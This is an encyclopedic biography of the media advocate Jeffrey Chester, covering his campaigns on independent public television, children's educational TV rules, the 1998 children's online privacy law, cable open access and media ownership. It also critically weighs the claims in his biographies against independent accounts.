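# Jeffrey Chester: from media activism to the Center for Digital Democracy

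## From journalism to media policy: public television, cable and children's programmes, 1975–1996

Jeffrey (Jeff) Chester is an American consumer advocate who has worked on television, internet and advertising policy since the 1980s. He and his wife, the media scholar Kathryn Montgomery, founded the Center for Media Education (CME), a Washington nonprofit that campaigned for the 1998 US law on children's online privacy. Since 2001 he has run its successor, the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD).

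Most of his campaigns have tried to influence two federal agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, cable and telecommunications. A television station needs an FCC licence to broadcast, and must show that it has served the public when it applies for renewal every few years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, and can investigate companies and bring cases against them for unfair or deceptive practices. Congress often writes the laws that both agencies apply in loose terms and leaves the agencies to decide what the words require, so a group with only a few staff can argue for its own interpretation.

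Media advocates use fairly standard methods. Before the FCC adopts a rule, it generally has to invite public comment, and anyone may petition it to start a proceeding. Members of the public can also ask it not to renew a station's licence, though they had no standing to do so before 1966, as Kirkpatrick notes in *Bringing Blue Skies Down to Earth*. At the FTC, advocates usually file a complaint that lays out evidence against a company. The agency is free to ignore it. Research supplies the evidence, and press coverage makes it more awkward for officials to do nothing. Describing one of his later campaigns in the interview *Media By the People* (2011), Chester listed "studies, major news stories, organizing, pressure" and a lot of troublemaking.

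Chester took a BA in psychology at California State University, San Francisco, in 1975 and a master's degree in social work at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1978, according to SourceWatch's *Jeffrey Chester*, which reprints a biography from a media reform coalition. The reference entry *Chester, Jeff* gives the same dates and lists psychiatric social worker, investigative journalist and documentary filmmaker as his earlier occupations. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Our Staff* page adds that he was a "Jungian-oriented psychotherapist". His work is said to have appeared on public television and radio and in many print publications, but none of these biographies gives the title of any article or film from those years.

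### The Independent Television Service

His first known policy campaign concerned money for independent filmmakers. Congress funds public television largely through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private nonprofit. Independent producers argued that the system had owed them support since its creation in 1967 but had never really provided it. The Shorenstein Center's *Documentary at Risk* recounts how the filmmaker Pamela Yates told a public hearing that an independent producer controls both the budget and the content of the programme, so a director whose executive producer had the final cut did not qualify. In November 1987 another filmmaker, Loni Ding, argued the case for support before a congressional subcommittee on behalf of independent producers, whose number she put at about 10,000.

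Lawrence Sapadin, who ran the trade association the Association of Independent Video and Filmmakers, did much of the lobbying. He and a coalition lobbied Congress for three years, according to The Independent's *The History and Legacy of AIVF (Association of Independent Video and Filmmakers)*. Ronald Reagan was president and arts budgets were shrinking, so the coalition avoided sounding like liberals who needed a grant. Sapadin recalled that they presented independents as a more diverse and locally driven alternative to public television, which many people had come to see as elitist.

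The effort succeeded when Reagan signed H.R. 4118, the Public Telecommunications Act of 1988, sponsored by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 4118* (1988) had informed him that he had until 8 November to act. The Act directed CPB to provide $6 million for independent producers through a new body, the Independent Television Service (ITVS).

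The Act did not settle who would pay for the new body's office and promotion. The two sides negotiated for most of a year, often heatedly, and Singer (1989) covered the dispute in *CPB ends dispute with ITVS* for the trade newspaper *Current*. CPB's president, Donald Ledwig, maintained that the corporation had no continuing obligation under the statute to cover overheads. Sapadin called this a breach of a signed agreement. Representative Henry Waxman, who sat on the committee that oversaw CPB, had already warned Ledwig that slow progress could endanger the corporation's own funding. In November 1989 CPB "voluntarily" committed $93,000 for the second half of the year, with later sums to come from its annual budget. ITVS has since funded more than 1,400 projects, by the Shorenstein Center's count.

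Chester's biographies describe his role in the campaign differently. He "co-directed" it according to the CDD version, "co-led" it according to the one on SourceWatch, and "led" it according to the one on the website of the documentary *Outfoxed*, which the profile page *Center for Digital Democracy* reproduces. Independent accounts do not credit him with a role. Singer's reports name Sapadin, Lawrence Daressa of the distributor California Newsreel, and Laurence Hall of a Californian producers' association. *The Independent* credits Sapadin and unnamed collaborators, and the Shorenstein Center's history names Ding, Sapadin and Daressa.

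This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because Singer was covering the talks held after the law passed and The Independent was telling the story of Sapadin's own organisation. Either might easily have left out an organiser who had lobbied Congress in 1987 or 1988. Chester plausibly shared in the coalition's work, but the claim that he "led" it, rather than "co-led" it, is hard to reconcile with the accounts of people who were there.

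### Artists, cable and a new nonprofit

The same difficulty comes up with the National Campaign for Freedom of Expression, an artists' rights group that began work in 1990. Chester's biographies call him a co-founder. Art Matters, the foundation that paid for the group's start, names only Joy Silverman and Alexander Gray in its history, *The National Campaign for Freedom of Expression*, and says it gave them fellowships for the purpose. In the summer of 1990 the head of the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts funding agency, vetoed grants to four performance artists. One of them, Karen Finley, recalled in Salon (2000) that Silverman was among those who helped the four sue for their money. The group advised artists under attack on lawyers, the press and coalition-building until it closed in 2000.

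According to the *Outfoxed* biography, Chester created the Teledemocracy Project for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in 1991. The project focused on cable television. Congress had lifted most cable price controls in 1984, and most households had only one company to choose from. *Ralph Nader/Cable TV/Information Networks* (Nader, 1992), an appeal for signatures emailed in April of that year, describes the project's main idea. Cable companies would have to enclose a notice with their bills inviting subscribers to join a local consumer group. The group would repay the extra cost of the insert, fund itself through membership fees and represent subscribers before regulators and legislators. Nader took the model from the Citizens Utility Boards, which represented electricity and telephone customers in several states and had 170,000 members in Illinois.

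A House subcommittee had already removed the proposal from the pending cable bill by voice vote, and Nader wanted the full committee to restore it. The project's contact was Jim Donahue, and the letter does not mention Chester. This is broadly consistent with the biography, since by then Chester had moved to CME, which the letter lists as a separate endorser.

Sources disagree about when CME was founded. CDD gives 1991, while the biographies on SourceWatch and the *Outfoxed* site give 1992, and nobody explains the discrepancy. The organisation was certainly active by 16 April 1992, the date on Nader's appeal letter, so the two dates may be only months apart.

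Montgomery had studied this kind of pressure as a scholar before she came to CME. She had a doctorate in film and television from the University of California, Los Angeles, and in 1989 had published *Target: Prime Time*, a book on advocacy groups and their struggles over television entertainment. She was CME's president until 2003 and Chester its executive director until 2000, though in the early years the press called them co-directors. How they divided the daily work is less clear. Two newspaper quotations from the coverage of their first big campaign give the impression that she explained the research and he commented on the politics.

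### Children's television

The campaign centred on a vaguely worded requirement in the Children's Television Act of 1990. To have its licence renewed, a station had to have shown programmes "specifically designed" to serve children's educational and informational needs, but Congress did not say how many. In 1991 the FCC decided that at least some had to be of standard length, rather than short inserts between cartoons, but declined to set a weekly minimum. Advocates thought the law was weak because the FCC almost never took away a licence over programming.

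CME responded by examining the renewal applications of 58 stations in eight states, the first stations that had to file under the new law. The Institute for Public Representation, a legal clinic at Georgetown University, helped with the study. Walsh (1992) reported the results in the *Education Week* article *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare*. CME found that few commercial stations had added educational programmes and that many had written new descriptions of old ones. A Detroit station said an episode of *Super Mario Brothers* taught self-confidence, and a New Orleans station said communication and trust were taught by a rerun of *Leave It to Beaver* in which one boy confronts another with his fist. CME also found that stations that had bought real educational series tended to run them at 5:30 or 6 in the morning. The group asked the FCC for an inquiry and stricter reporting,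 and asked Congress for hearings.

The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's lobby, objected that the applications covered only the first months of the law. Its lawyer Valerie Schulte said stations had thrown in "everything but the kitchen sink" because they could not tell what the FCC would accept. The criticism of the study's reach was fair, since CME had measured what stations claimed in an early batch of filings, and a station that padded its list might still have included some decent programmes. But Schulte also conceded most of CME's case, that the standard was too loose for anyone to know what it meant.

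Chester recalled in *Media By the People* that the study found stations listing both *The Jetsons* and *The Flintstones*, and that it made the front page of the *New York Times*. Walsh's report mentions *The Jetsons* but not *The Flintstones*. The media criticism group FAIR cites a *New York Times* article of 4 October 1992 in which the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles were supposedly teaching nutrition. The *Times* therefore covered the story within days, though not necessarily on the front page.

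Five months later, on 2 March 1993, the FCC voted to open an inquiry. In its notice, the commission complained that stations were offering *The Flintstones* and *G.I. Joe* as educational. It suggested a guideline of one hour of standard-length educational programmes during the week and another at the weekend. Stations that met it could expect less scrutiny at renewal. The commission had also held up seven stations' renewals and demanded more information from them, according to Deseret News' *Most Cartoons Fall From the FCC's Grace*. Chester told Walsh (1993), in *F.C.C. Proposes Tighter Rules on Educational TV*, that the FCC had "finally awakened after 12 years" and that broadcasters would be "working feverishly" to weaken whatever it did.

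He was right about the second part, and the argument lasted another three years. Broadcasters first said that Congress had considered quotas in 1990 and rejected them. By 1995, members of Congress were pressing for a firm number, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Push New Rules for Children's TV* reported two more objections from the industry. Broadcasters said a federal minimum would infringe the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and be an unreasonable financial burden.

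The free-speech objection is serious, since a government that told a newspaper what to print would lose in any American court. The usual reply is that a broadcaster, unlike a newspaper, holds an exclusive licence to a public frequency that others would like to use, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) that the government may attach public duties to such a privilege. A minimum number of hours also lets the station choose the subject and the point of view. The complaint about cost was weaker, because broadcasters were also saying that they already showed more than three hours of educational programming a week. A three-hour minimum would therefore have cost them little, unless their total depended on programmes like the *Donahue* talk show about teenage sex that a Cincinnati station had listed, which would have been a reason to adopt the rule.

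In 1996 the FCC settled on three hours a week of educational children's programmes. As in the 1993 proposal, the figure was a guideline for licence renewals, and a station that fell short could still try to show that its other efforts were as good. According to Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar*, a programme counted only if education was a significant purpose, it ran for at least half an hour, and it aired weekly between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., which ruled out the 5:30 a.m. slot.

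CME had asked for ten hours. Chester said in 2011 that it had deliberately asked for more than it expected to get, because the industry would beat the number down, and that three "was where I expected it to be from the start". That may be true, but people often remember having wanted the result they got. The two hours that the FCC had first suggested are a more useful comparison, because the final figure was higher despite the lobbying.

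Chester says that he and Montgomery "forced" the FCC to act, and the timing supports much of that claim. They asked for an inquiry in the autumn of 1992, and by March the FCC had opened one into the abuse they had documented. But Peggy Charren, the founder of Action for Children's Television, had spent years getting the Act through Congress. Bill Clinton's election then changed the leadership of the FCC, and his new chairman, Reed Hundt, wanted a numerical requirement. CME gave these people an example that any parent could understand.

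The rule did not guarantee the quality of the programmes, because the FCC let stations certify their own shows. Schmitt (1999), for the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, assessed the educational strength of programmes that stations in Philadelphia and elsewhere aired in the rule's second year. According to FAIR, Annenberg's research that year found that about a fifth of the supposedly educational programming had little or no educational value. In a later report, the advocacy group Children Now acknowledged that broadcasters were airing their three hours but doubted that they were honouring the spirit of the Act. The FCC loosened the requirements in 2019, after one of its commissioners had called them "onerous", according to the Wikipedia article *Regulations on children's television programming in the United States*.

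### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

While the children's television case dragged on, Congress was overhauling communications law. In 1993 Chester helped found the Telecommunications Policy Roundtable, a coalition of nonprofits that wanted a say in the Clinton administration's plans for a national information network, and helped write its statement of principles. He then played "a key role" in opposing looser ownership limits for broadcasters, newspapers and cable companies. Both claims come from his SourceWatch biography, and neither has outside confirmation. His biographies also report that *Newsweek* named him one of the internet's fifty most influential people in 1996, which at least suggests that Washington reporters knew of him.

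Chester's side mostly lost on media ownership. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own. It also allowed one owner's television stations to reach 35 per cent of the country's households, up from 25 per cent. The Act left in place the FCC's ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market.

The Act did include one large gain for groups worried about who would be left off the new networks. It required the FCC to arrange cheaper telecommunications services for schools and libraries, under a provision sponsored by Senators Olympia Snowe and Jay Rockefeller. The resulting subsidy, known as the E-Rate, offered discounts of 20 to 90 per cent from a fund that telephone companies paid into. CDD's staff page says that CME played "a prominent role" in developing the E-Rate but does not describe that role.

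## The campaign for a children's online privacy law, 1995–2000

The case for the E-Rate rested on the assumption that the internet would be good for children. Montgomery broadly shared that hope until October 1995, when she attended Digital Kids, an advertising industry seminar in New York. Big Education Ape's *COPPA in the Smart Home* (2018), a repost of a profile of the couple, describes her growing panic as she heard about online playgrounds where children could befriend corporate mascots such as Ronald McDonald. Back in Washington, she told Chester and the rest of CME's staff what she had heard, and they started on a report right away.

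Montgomery was recalling this more than twenty years later, but CME quoted some of the speakers at the time. Erica Gruen, who ran the interactive arm of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, told the seminar that there was nothing else like the online world "for advertisers to build relationships with kids". Her agency had hired psychologists and anthropologists to study children, and they found that children online quickly entered a "flow state" of total absorption. Gruen warned that children would dislike any advertisement that interrupted it, so the obvious step was to build the advertisement into the game. The larger aim was what the trade called one-to-one marketing. Through a website, advertisers could learn one boy's name and tastes and tailor their pitch to him, instead of showing the same commercial to every boy watching television on a Saturday morning.

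### *Web of Deception*

CME released its findings on 28 March in *Web of Deception* (Montgomery and Pasnik, 1996). Shelley Pasnik coordinated CME's work on children and the internet. Chester appears only in the acknowledgements, as does CME's counsel, Angela Campbell of the Georgetown clinic that had helped with the children's television study.

CME's staff had spent six months looking at websites and the children's areas of services such as America Online, reading the trade press and interviewing people in the business. The site for the film *Batman Forever* urged "good citizens of the Web" to fill in a Gotham census that included a question about how likely they were to buy the film on video. An area of the Microsoft Network offered children a chance to win a Sony Discman if they answered questions about themselves. CME also registered with Kellogg's and Pepsi as a five-year-old. Kellogg's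 sent a Valentine's message signed "Love, Snap! Crackle! Pop!", and Pepsi sent a reminder to enter a contest for a $25,000 computer shopping spree.

The report asked the FTC to investigate and proposed five rules. Websites should not collect personal information from children, including what they clicked on, and nobody should sell it. Sites should label advertising and keep it separate from other content. Children's pages should not link directly to advertisers' sites, mascots should not interact with children, and companies should not tailor advertisements to an individual child. The first rule applied even if parents consented. Montgomery and Pasnik thought parents were badly placed to supervise, since children often used the computer alone and understood it better than their parents did.

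The national PTA, the parents' and teachers' association, joined CME in calling for government controls, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Internet Marketing to Kids Is Seen as a Web of Deceit*. *Cyber Seducers?* (1996), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, was scornful and called the web "an enormous boon for scaremongers". It had a point about the tone of CME's report, *Web of Deception*, which mixed what CME saw with forecasts of what marketers would soon do, some of them from marketers who had their own reasons to exaggerate. Most of the report's examples were famous brands, so it could show that large companies used these methods on small children, but not how common the methods were.

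### The KidsCom complaint

On 13 May 1996 CME asked the FTC to act against KidsCom, a "communications playground" for children aged 4 to 15. Its owner, SpectraCom, offered market research to companies that wanted children's opinions of new products. According to the FTC staff's reply, *Petition Requesting Investigation of, and Enforcement Action Against SpectraCom, Inc* (1997), children had to complete a survey called "Who Do You Wanna Be?" to enter the site. It asked for their name, sex, birthday, email address, home address, number of family members and school grade (the options included kindergarten).

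Once inside, children could answer more questions about products they liked and earn KidsKash to spend on prizes. A pen-pal service gave a child's first name, age, email address and interests to other registered users. Another section, New Stuff for Kids, presented products as if KidsCom had sought them out for children. According to CME, the manufacturers had supplied press releases and had to donate goods worth at least $1,000.

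Jodie Bernstein, who directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, answered Montgomery and Chester after fourteen months, on 15 July 1997. She wrote that several of these practices had probably broken the law. She considered it deceptive to tell children that their answers would earn points without also disclosing the market research, and said this disclosure had to go to a parent because many children that young could not understand it. Giving out a child's contact details without a parent's knowledge was likely to be unfair, since an adult posing as a child could have used the pen-pal service. She also found the disguised advertisements deceptive.

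The FTC staff did not confirm all of CME's claims. *Web of Deception* had accused KidsCom of covert tracking, based largely on SpectraCom's own boasts about its software, but the staff found no cookies, no log of each computer's path through the site and no advertisements tailored to individual children. The staff recommended no enforcement, partly because outside companies had received only anonymous, combined survey results and partly because KidsCom had changed its practices. It now emailed parents when a child registered, and it would not release pen-pal details until a parent had returned a signed form by fax or post.

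The reasoning in Bernstein's letter mattered more to the campaign than the lack of a penalty. The letter was a staff opinion and did not bind the five commissioners, but it was the first time the FTC had applied its general powers to notice and consent for collecting children's data online. The signed form was also a working example of how a website could verify a parent's consent.

### From self-regulation to a request for a law

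The FTC had held its first workshop on internet privacy in April 1995, before Montgomery went to New York, and it wanted companies to solve the problem themselves. It had reason to be cautious, because Congress had cut back the agency's powers after it tried to restrict television advertising to children in the late 1970s. Commissioner Starek (1997) told lawyers in *Advertising and Promotion Law 1997* that cases involving children often raised "difficult questions about the appropriate role of government". The Center for Media Education and the Consumer Federation of America, which had drafted guidelines together, told the agency in 1997 that the threats to children's privacy had worsened in the two years since it first took up the subject.

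Chester has said that the Clinton administration and the industry both opposed regulation at first. The FTC's records support his account of the industry, which argued throughout the workshops that self-regulation would be more efficient than government rules. Montgomery, in *Promoting Safeguards for Young People in the Digital Media & Marketing System*, also recalls a "hands-off" White House that CME had to persuade to make an exception for children. Chester is right about the administration's general policy but slightly overstates its opposition to regulation where children were concerned. In its electronic commerce policy of July 1997, the White House relied on the private sector to protect privacy, but it named children's data as a particular concern and warned that government might have to act. By the end of July 1998, Vice President Al Gore was calling for a law.

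The FTC changed its position after surveying commercial websites in March 1998. Its staff examined more than 1,400 sites, including 212 children's sites drawn from Yahooligans!, a web directory for children. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998) reported the results to Congress that June in *Privacy Online*.

| What the website did | Share of the 212 children's sites |
|---|---|
| Collected personal information from children | 89% |
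| Made any statement about its information practices | 54% |
| Told children to ask a parent first | 23% |
| Let parents have information deleted or block its future use | 8% |
| Said it would notify parents | 7% |
| Required a parent's consent beforehand | 1% (3 sites) |

The 54 per cent figure is generous, because the staff counted almost any remark, including "We reserve the right to do whatever we want with the information". One site asked children whether anyone had given them stocks or savings bonds and whether their parents owned mutual funds. The survey recorded what sites disclosed, which may differ from what they did, and the staff did not test for cookies. The sample was also not random, because it came from the Yahooligans! directory. But the FTC had announced in advance that it would use the directory, so companies had a chance to improve their sites, and nearly half the sites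 still posted no disclosure.

This was the evidence of scale that *Web of Deception* had lacked, and the FTC now asked Congress for a privacy law covering only children. The agency could already pursue companies that deceived people, as it did that summer with the web host GeoCities, which had allegedly broken its promises by passing on members' details. But it doubted that it could order every children's site to contact parents. For adults, it still hoped that companies would improve, and the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999) still advised against a general privacy law.

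The FTC's proposal also drew a good deal on the industry's own guidelines. In April 1997 the advertisers' Children's Advertising Review Unit had issued guidelines that required a parent's prior consent when information would let someone contact a child offline, would appear in public, or would go to another company. The FTC recommended a law that required consent in the same three situations. Part of the industry had already accepted the principle in its guidelines, which made it harder to argue that the principle was unworkable.

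### What Congress passed and what it left out

Senators Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican, introduced their bill on 17 July 1998. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, supported it before a Senate subcommittee on 23 September. *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), the prepared testimony he gave for the FTC, cites CME's petition as the origin of the agency's guidance to websites. It also describes how sexual predators used the internet to find children, but acknowledges that there was "little evidence directly linking commercial data collection to these problems". Fear of predators probably still helped the bill, since few politicians wanted to vote against protecting children from them.

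In the House, Edward Markey, who had sponsored the public television law of 1988, worked privacy provisions into a separate bill, the Child Online Protection Act, which restricted sexual material on the web and which the courts never allowed to take effect. According to the Congressional Record (1998), Representative Billy Tauzin thanked Markey on 7 October for having "improved it so much". Congress put both measures into a large spending bill that President Clinton signed on 21 October. According to a congressional research summary from International Information Programs, the wording of the privacy part came from Bryan's bill. That part became the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), just over three months after Bryan had introduced his bill, and took effect on 21 April 2000.

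Teenagers lost the most in the process. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (1998), as Bryan introduced it, had two levels of protection. Websites would need a parent's consent to collect personal information from children under 13. For older children, they would have to make reasonable efforts to notify parents and let them stop the collection, though the draft set the upper age limit at 16 in one clause and 17 in another. The FTC had recommended much the same two levels. The final Act protects only children under 13.

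Montgomery lists age limits among the campaign's main difficulties, along with the conflict between protecting young people and letting them take part. The second level of Bryan's bill gave the new rights to parents, but a fifteen-year-old looking for advice about sex or trouble at home might have good reason not to want a website to write to their parents. Congress could have given those rights to teenagers themselves, but the bill did not offer that option.

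CME also gave up most of its original list. Congress allowed data collection with consent where CME had wanted no collection, and it enacted none of the four rules on advertising. Websites could still have a character such as a cartoon tiger chat with children, provided that they handled the children's data properly. But the final Act included one useful rule that was missing from Bryan's draft. To address offers like the Discman, it barred websites from requiring children to disclose more than was reasonably necessary to take part in a game or prize offer.

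In *Creating a Quality Digital Media Culture in the Big Data Era*, Montgomery and Chester say they "spearheaded the national campaign" for the law. The FTC's own documents cite CME's petition by name and build on the answer to it, so this claim has better outside support than most claims about Chester's early career. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Web of Deception* page goes further and says the report "triggered COPPA", but this leaves out the workshops the FTC was already planning and holding. Markey also has a claim to credit. According to the Congressional Record's *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act*, he told the Senate in 2026 that he had "passed the original" Act.

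Chester's personal contribution is harder to measure. Montgomery co-wrote the report. Chester was CME's executive director and a joint recipient of the FTC's letter, and he spoke to reporters, describing cookies as "Orwellian". Katharina Kopp, who later became deputy director of the Center for Digital Democracy, was "a key policy advocate" during the law's passage and implementation, according to the center's staff page.

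### How the law works

COPPA covers commercial websites and online services directed to children under 13. It also covers general-audience services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Signs that a site is directed to children include its subject matter, language and use of cartoon characters. Most nonprofits are exempt.

Under the Act, a games site that wants a nine-year-old's name and home address must post a notice explaining what it collects, how it uses the information and whether it shares it. The site must also notify a parent directly and then get verifiable parental consent, which means permission it has checked by a reasonable method, given the technology available. The FTC's first rule under the Act used a sliding scale. If the site kept the information to itself, an email from the parent and a follow-up step were enough.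 If it shared the information or let the child post it publicly, it needed stronger proof, such as a signed form, a credit card transaction or a call to trained staff. The Act makes a few exceptions. For example, a site can answer a child's single question by email and then delete the address.

Parents can ask to see what a site has collected from their child and can forbid any further use of it. The site must also keep the information secure. Industry groups may write guidelines, known as safe harbours, and a company that follows guidelines approved by the FTC counts as complying with the law. The FTC can seek civil penalties from companies that break the rules, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents, but the Act gives parents no right to sue.

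### Criticisms of the law

The most familiar complaint about the law is that children lie about their age. A general website has duties under the law only if it knows that a user is under 13, so the easiest policy is to ask for a birth date and turn younger children away. Children who understand this enter an earlier year. In 2011 danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American parents. More than half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, although Facebook's minimum age was 13, and most of those parents had helped to open it. The law was intended to put parents in charge, but it led many of them to help their children get round an age limit. The children then lost the law's protection because the company believed they were older.

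Small websites complained about the cost. Chief Marketer's *COPPA Compliance Hurts Marketers, Congress Told* reports testimony to a House subcommittee by Jonathan Zuck, who ran a technology trade association. He said that Zeeks.com had removed all its interactive features because compliance would cost $200,000 a year, and that another children's site, Freezone, was paying $100,000. Zuck was speaking for an industry that wanted relief, and a site that runs chat rooms for children would need to pay for some supervision under any law. Still, a fixed cost burdens a small company more than it does Disney. Defenders of the law can reply that the cost depends largely on how much information a site collects, so a site can avoid most of it by asking children for less. Montgomery concedes that COPPA was "somewhat narrow in scope" but maintains that it curtailed many of the worst practices.

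Advocates themselves dislike the cut-off at 13. Johnson (2020) complains that the law treats teenagers no differently from adults. *Differing views on COPPA* (Collier, 2010) describes a Senate hearing at which Montgomery and the privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg asked Congress to extend the Act to 13- to 17-year-olds. Collier noticed that neither mentioned how this might affect teenagers' free speech. Extending the Act might also require sites to check everybody's age, because teenagers use the same websites as adults. Montgomery and Chester have since argued for giving adolescents more control over their own information, which avoids the problem of parental notice in Bryan's draft but not the problem of checking ages.

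A more basic criticism is that parents are the wrong people to rely on, even for younger children. Citron and Waldman (2025), in *Rethinking Youth Privacy*, want lawmakers to move away from exclusive parental control and make companies responsible for how much data they gather. CME expressed a similar doubt about parents in 1996.

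## Founding the Center for Digital Democracy: internet access, media ownership and online advertising, 2000–2007

By the time COPPA took effect in April 2000, Chester was also campaigning over who would control the cables that were starting to bring fast internet into American homes. That year he set up a project at CME on open access, the demand that owners of cable and telephone networks let competing internet providers use their lines on fair terms. According to SourceWatch, he founded the Center for Digital Democracy in 2001 and moved the project there. Montgomery stayed at CME until 2003, when she left to become a professor at American University.

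The Stern Family Fund, which supported scrutiny of powerful institutions, gave CDD $100,000, as Next TV's *Center for Digital Democracy lands major grant* reported. The MacArthur Foundation's grant page, *Center for Digital Democracy*, lists another $225,000 over three years from 2002. Chester wanted the new group to do more than lobby regulators. In its mission statement, CDD called for an online "commons" of noncommercial services and urged nonprofits to make their own broadband programmes. The idea came partly from public broadcasting. In *Remember Community Access As Broadband Technology Rises*, Chester (2000) argued that reserving network space for civic uses would achieve little unless somebody also sustained the programmes.

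CDD has given two dates for its founding. Its staff page gives 1991 and treats CME as an earlier name for the same organization, while an April 2025 press release in CDD's *Publishings Digital Consumer* gives 2001 and calls CME a predecessor. The later date is better, because CME carried on separately under Montgomery and Next TV called the new group a spin-off. Montgomery's entry on the staff page also describes CME as "the predecessor organization." The earlier date lets CDD count the children's privacy law among its own achievements, which is fair to the people involved but confuses which organization was responsible.

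### Open access and AOL Time Warner

At the end of the 1990s, most Americans with internet access used a telephone modem. Telephone companies had to connect calls to anyone, so a customer could dial any of more than 6,000 internet providers. Cable companies, which had no such duty, generally sold fast internet service through one provider that they owned or had chosen. A customer who preferred another provider had to pay for both.

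Chester set out his objections in an essay for The American Prospect (2001). The magazine's website dates it to November 2001, but he evidently wrote it before January 2000, because it treats America Online (AOL), the largest internet provider, as an opponent of the cable industry. He worried more about control of the traffic than about the double bill. A cable company could deliver its own films and its partners' pages at full speed and leave everybody else in "the slower lanes". Cisco, which made network equipment, was already telling cable companies they could profit by selling "express" services to premium customers.

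William Kennard, the FCC's chairman, thought that leaving the cable companies alone was the quickest way to get fast connections built. AT&T had spent more than $100 billion on cable companies and needed to spend billions more on upgrades, which it had less reason to do if rivals could use the upgraded networks. Fewer than a million households had cable internet, and about 650,000 had DSL, the telephone companies' version, so it was early to call anyone a monopolist. Chester conceded that AT&T's wish for a closed network was "understandable". But he quoted a reply from Rich Bond of openNET, a coalition of internet providers, who said the FCC had been able to leave the internet unregulated only because the telephone network underneath it was open.

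AOL had been making the same case in an expensive campaign for open access that it began in 1998. Then, on 10 January 2000, it announced that it would merge with Time Warner, which owned cable systems (Lee 2000). Time Warner's Gerald Levin now wanted to take the issue away from government and "put it into the marketplace". In *The Threat to the Net*, published in The Nation that September, Chester predicted that the merged company and its competitors would turn the internet into commercial "walled gardens". They would choose customers' start pages and menus, and could slow down competing material.

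CME, Consumers Union, the Consumer Federation of America and the Media Access Project, a public-interest law firm, challenged the merger at the FCC in April 2000. The American Civil Liberties Union had joined the wider campaign two months earlier because it feared censorship by companies as well as government, according to the ACLU (2000). If regulators approved the deal anyway, the consumer groups wanted competing providers and websites to have a legal right to use the merged company's lines and set-top boxes. They also wanted the company to cut its ownership ties with AT&T, which held a stake in Time Warner's cable business.

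They got much of what they wanted on access but little on ownership. In December 2000 the FTC barred AOL Time Warner from selling AOL over Time Warner's main cable systems until it offered a rival, EarthLink, and required it to add two more providers soon afterwards. The FTC also barred the company from interfering with the content those rivals carried. In January 2001 the FCC added a condition that AOL open its instant messaging to competitors before offering advanced video versions, but the agency dropped the condition in 2003.

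The FTC's order lasted only five years and covered only one cable company. EarthLink reached Time Warner's customers, but the open market of the dial-up years never returned. But Chester had overestimated AOL. Its subscribers left for ordinary broadband, the merged company reported a loss of nearly $100 billion for 2002, and Time Warner separated from AOL in 2009.

Chester's biographies again disagree about his share of the credit. SourceWatch says he "co-led" the effort, while the profile page *Center for Digital Democracy* says he "led the successful campaign" at the FTC. "Co-led" is easier to believe, because four organisations challenged the merger together and Disney, a much richer opponent, also lobbied for conditions.

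In June 2005 the Supreme Court ended the wider fight over open access in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X*. It upheld the FCC's decision to classify cable internet as an "information service", which meant that cable companies did not have to carry rival providers. Chester responded in *Network Neutrality Now*, written with Gary O. Larson, a CDD writer and researcher who had also worked with him on two articles for *The Nation* in 2001 and 2002. They admitted defeat and correctly predicted that the FCC would soon give telephone companies the same freedom. They now demanded network neutrality, which would let a cable company keep its line to itself but forbid it to tamper with what customers sent and received, whereas open access would have let customers choose among many sellers of internet service on the same line.

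### Media ownership and public television

Michael Powell, who succeeded Kennard in 2001, wanted to loosen the limits on media ownership that had survived the Telecommunications Act of 1996. He argued that cable and the internet had given people many more sources of news, and that judges had begun to reject the old limits as poorly justified. In June 2003 the FCC voted 3–2 to let one owner's television stations reach 45 per cent of households, up from 35 per cent, and, in most larger markets, to let one company own both a newspaper and a television station.

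The National Rifle Association and the liberal group MoveOn, which rarely agreed, both opposed the new rules. Opponents sent the FCC and Congress well over a million messages. The Senate voted 55–40 that September to cancel the rules, but House leaders did not take up the measure. In January 2004, Congress instead settled on a national limit of 39 per cent, just high enough that Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation and CBS's owner, Viacom, did not have to sell any stations.

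A federal appeals court in Philadelphia had meanwhile stopped the rules from taking effect, and in June 2004 it sent most of them back to the FCC for better justification, so Powell's plan largely failed. The newspaper rule survived until the FCC repealed it in 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld that repeal in 2021.

SourceWatch credits CDD with "a pivotal role", and the profile page describes it as co-leading a two-year campaign. Chester took part, and attacked Murdoch's expansion in two articles for *The Nation* in 2003. But the Prometheus Radio Project, a Philadelphia group that helped communities start small radio stations, brought the court case with its lawyers at the Media Access Project. Two dissenting FCC commissioners, Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, drew crowds to public hearings around the country. A small Washington office could help to organise a movement of that size,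 but it could hardly have created it alone.

Chester's next campaign concerned the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which he had dealt with over independent films in the 1980s. Its chairman, Kenneth Tomlinson, believed public television leaned left. In May 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that he had secretly paid a consultant about $14,000 to record the political leanings of guests on programmes including *Now with Bill Moyers*. Two House Democrats then asked the corporation's inspector general to investigate.

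The inspector general reported in November 2005 that Tomlinson had broken the law governing the corporation by dealing directly with the makers of a conservative programme he favoured. He also appeared to have used "political tests" in choosing a new president. Tomlinson, who had already left the board, denied wrongdoing. Chester "led the campaign" to expose Tomlinson, according to his SourceWatch biography. That claim can only refer to Chester's advocacy, since reporters and the inspector general produced the decisive evidence.

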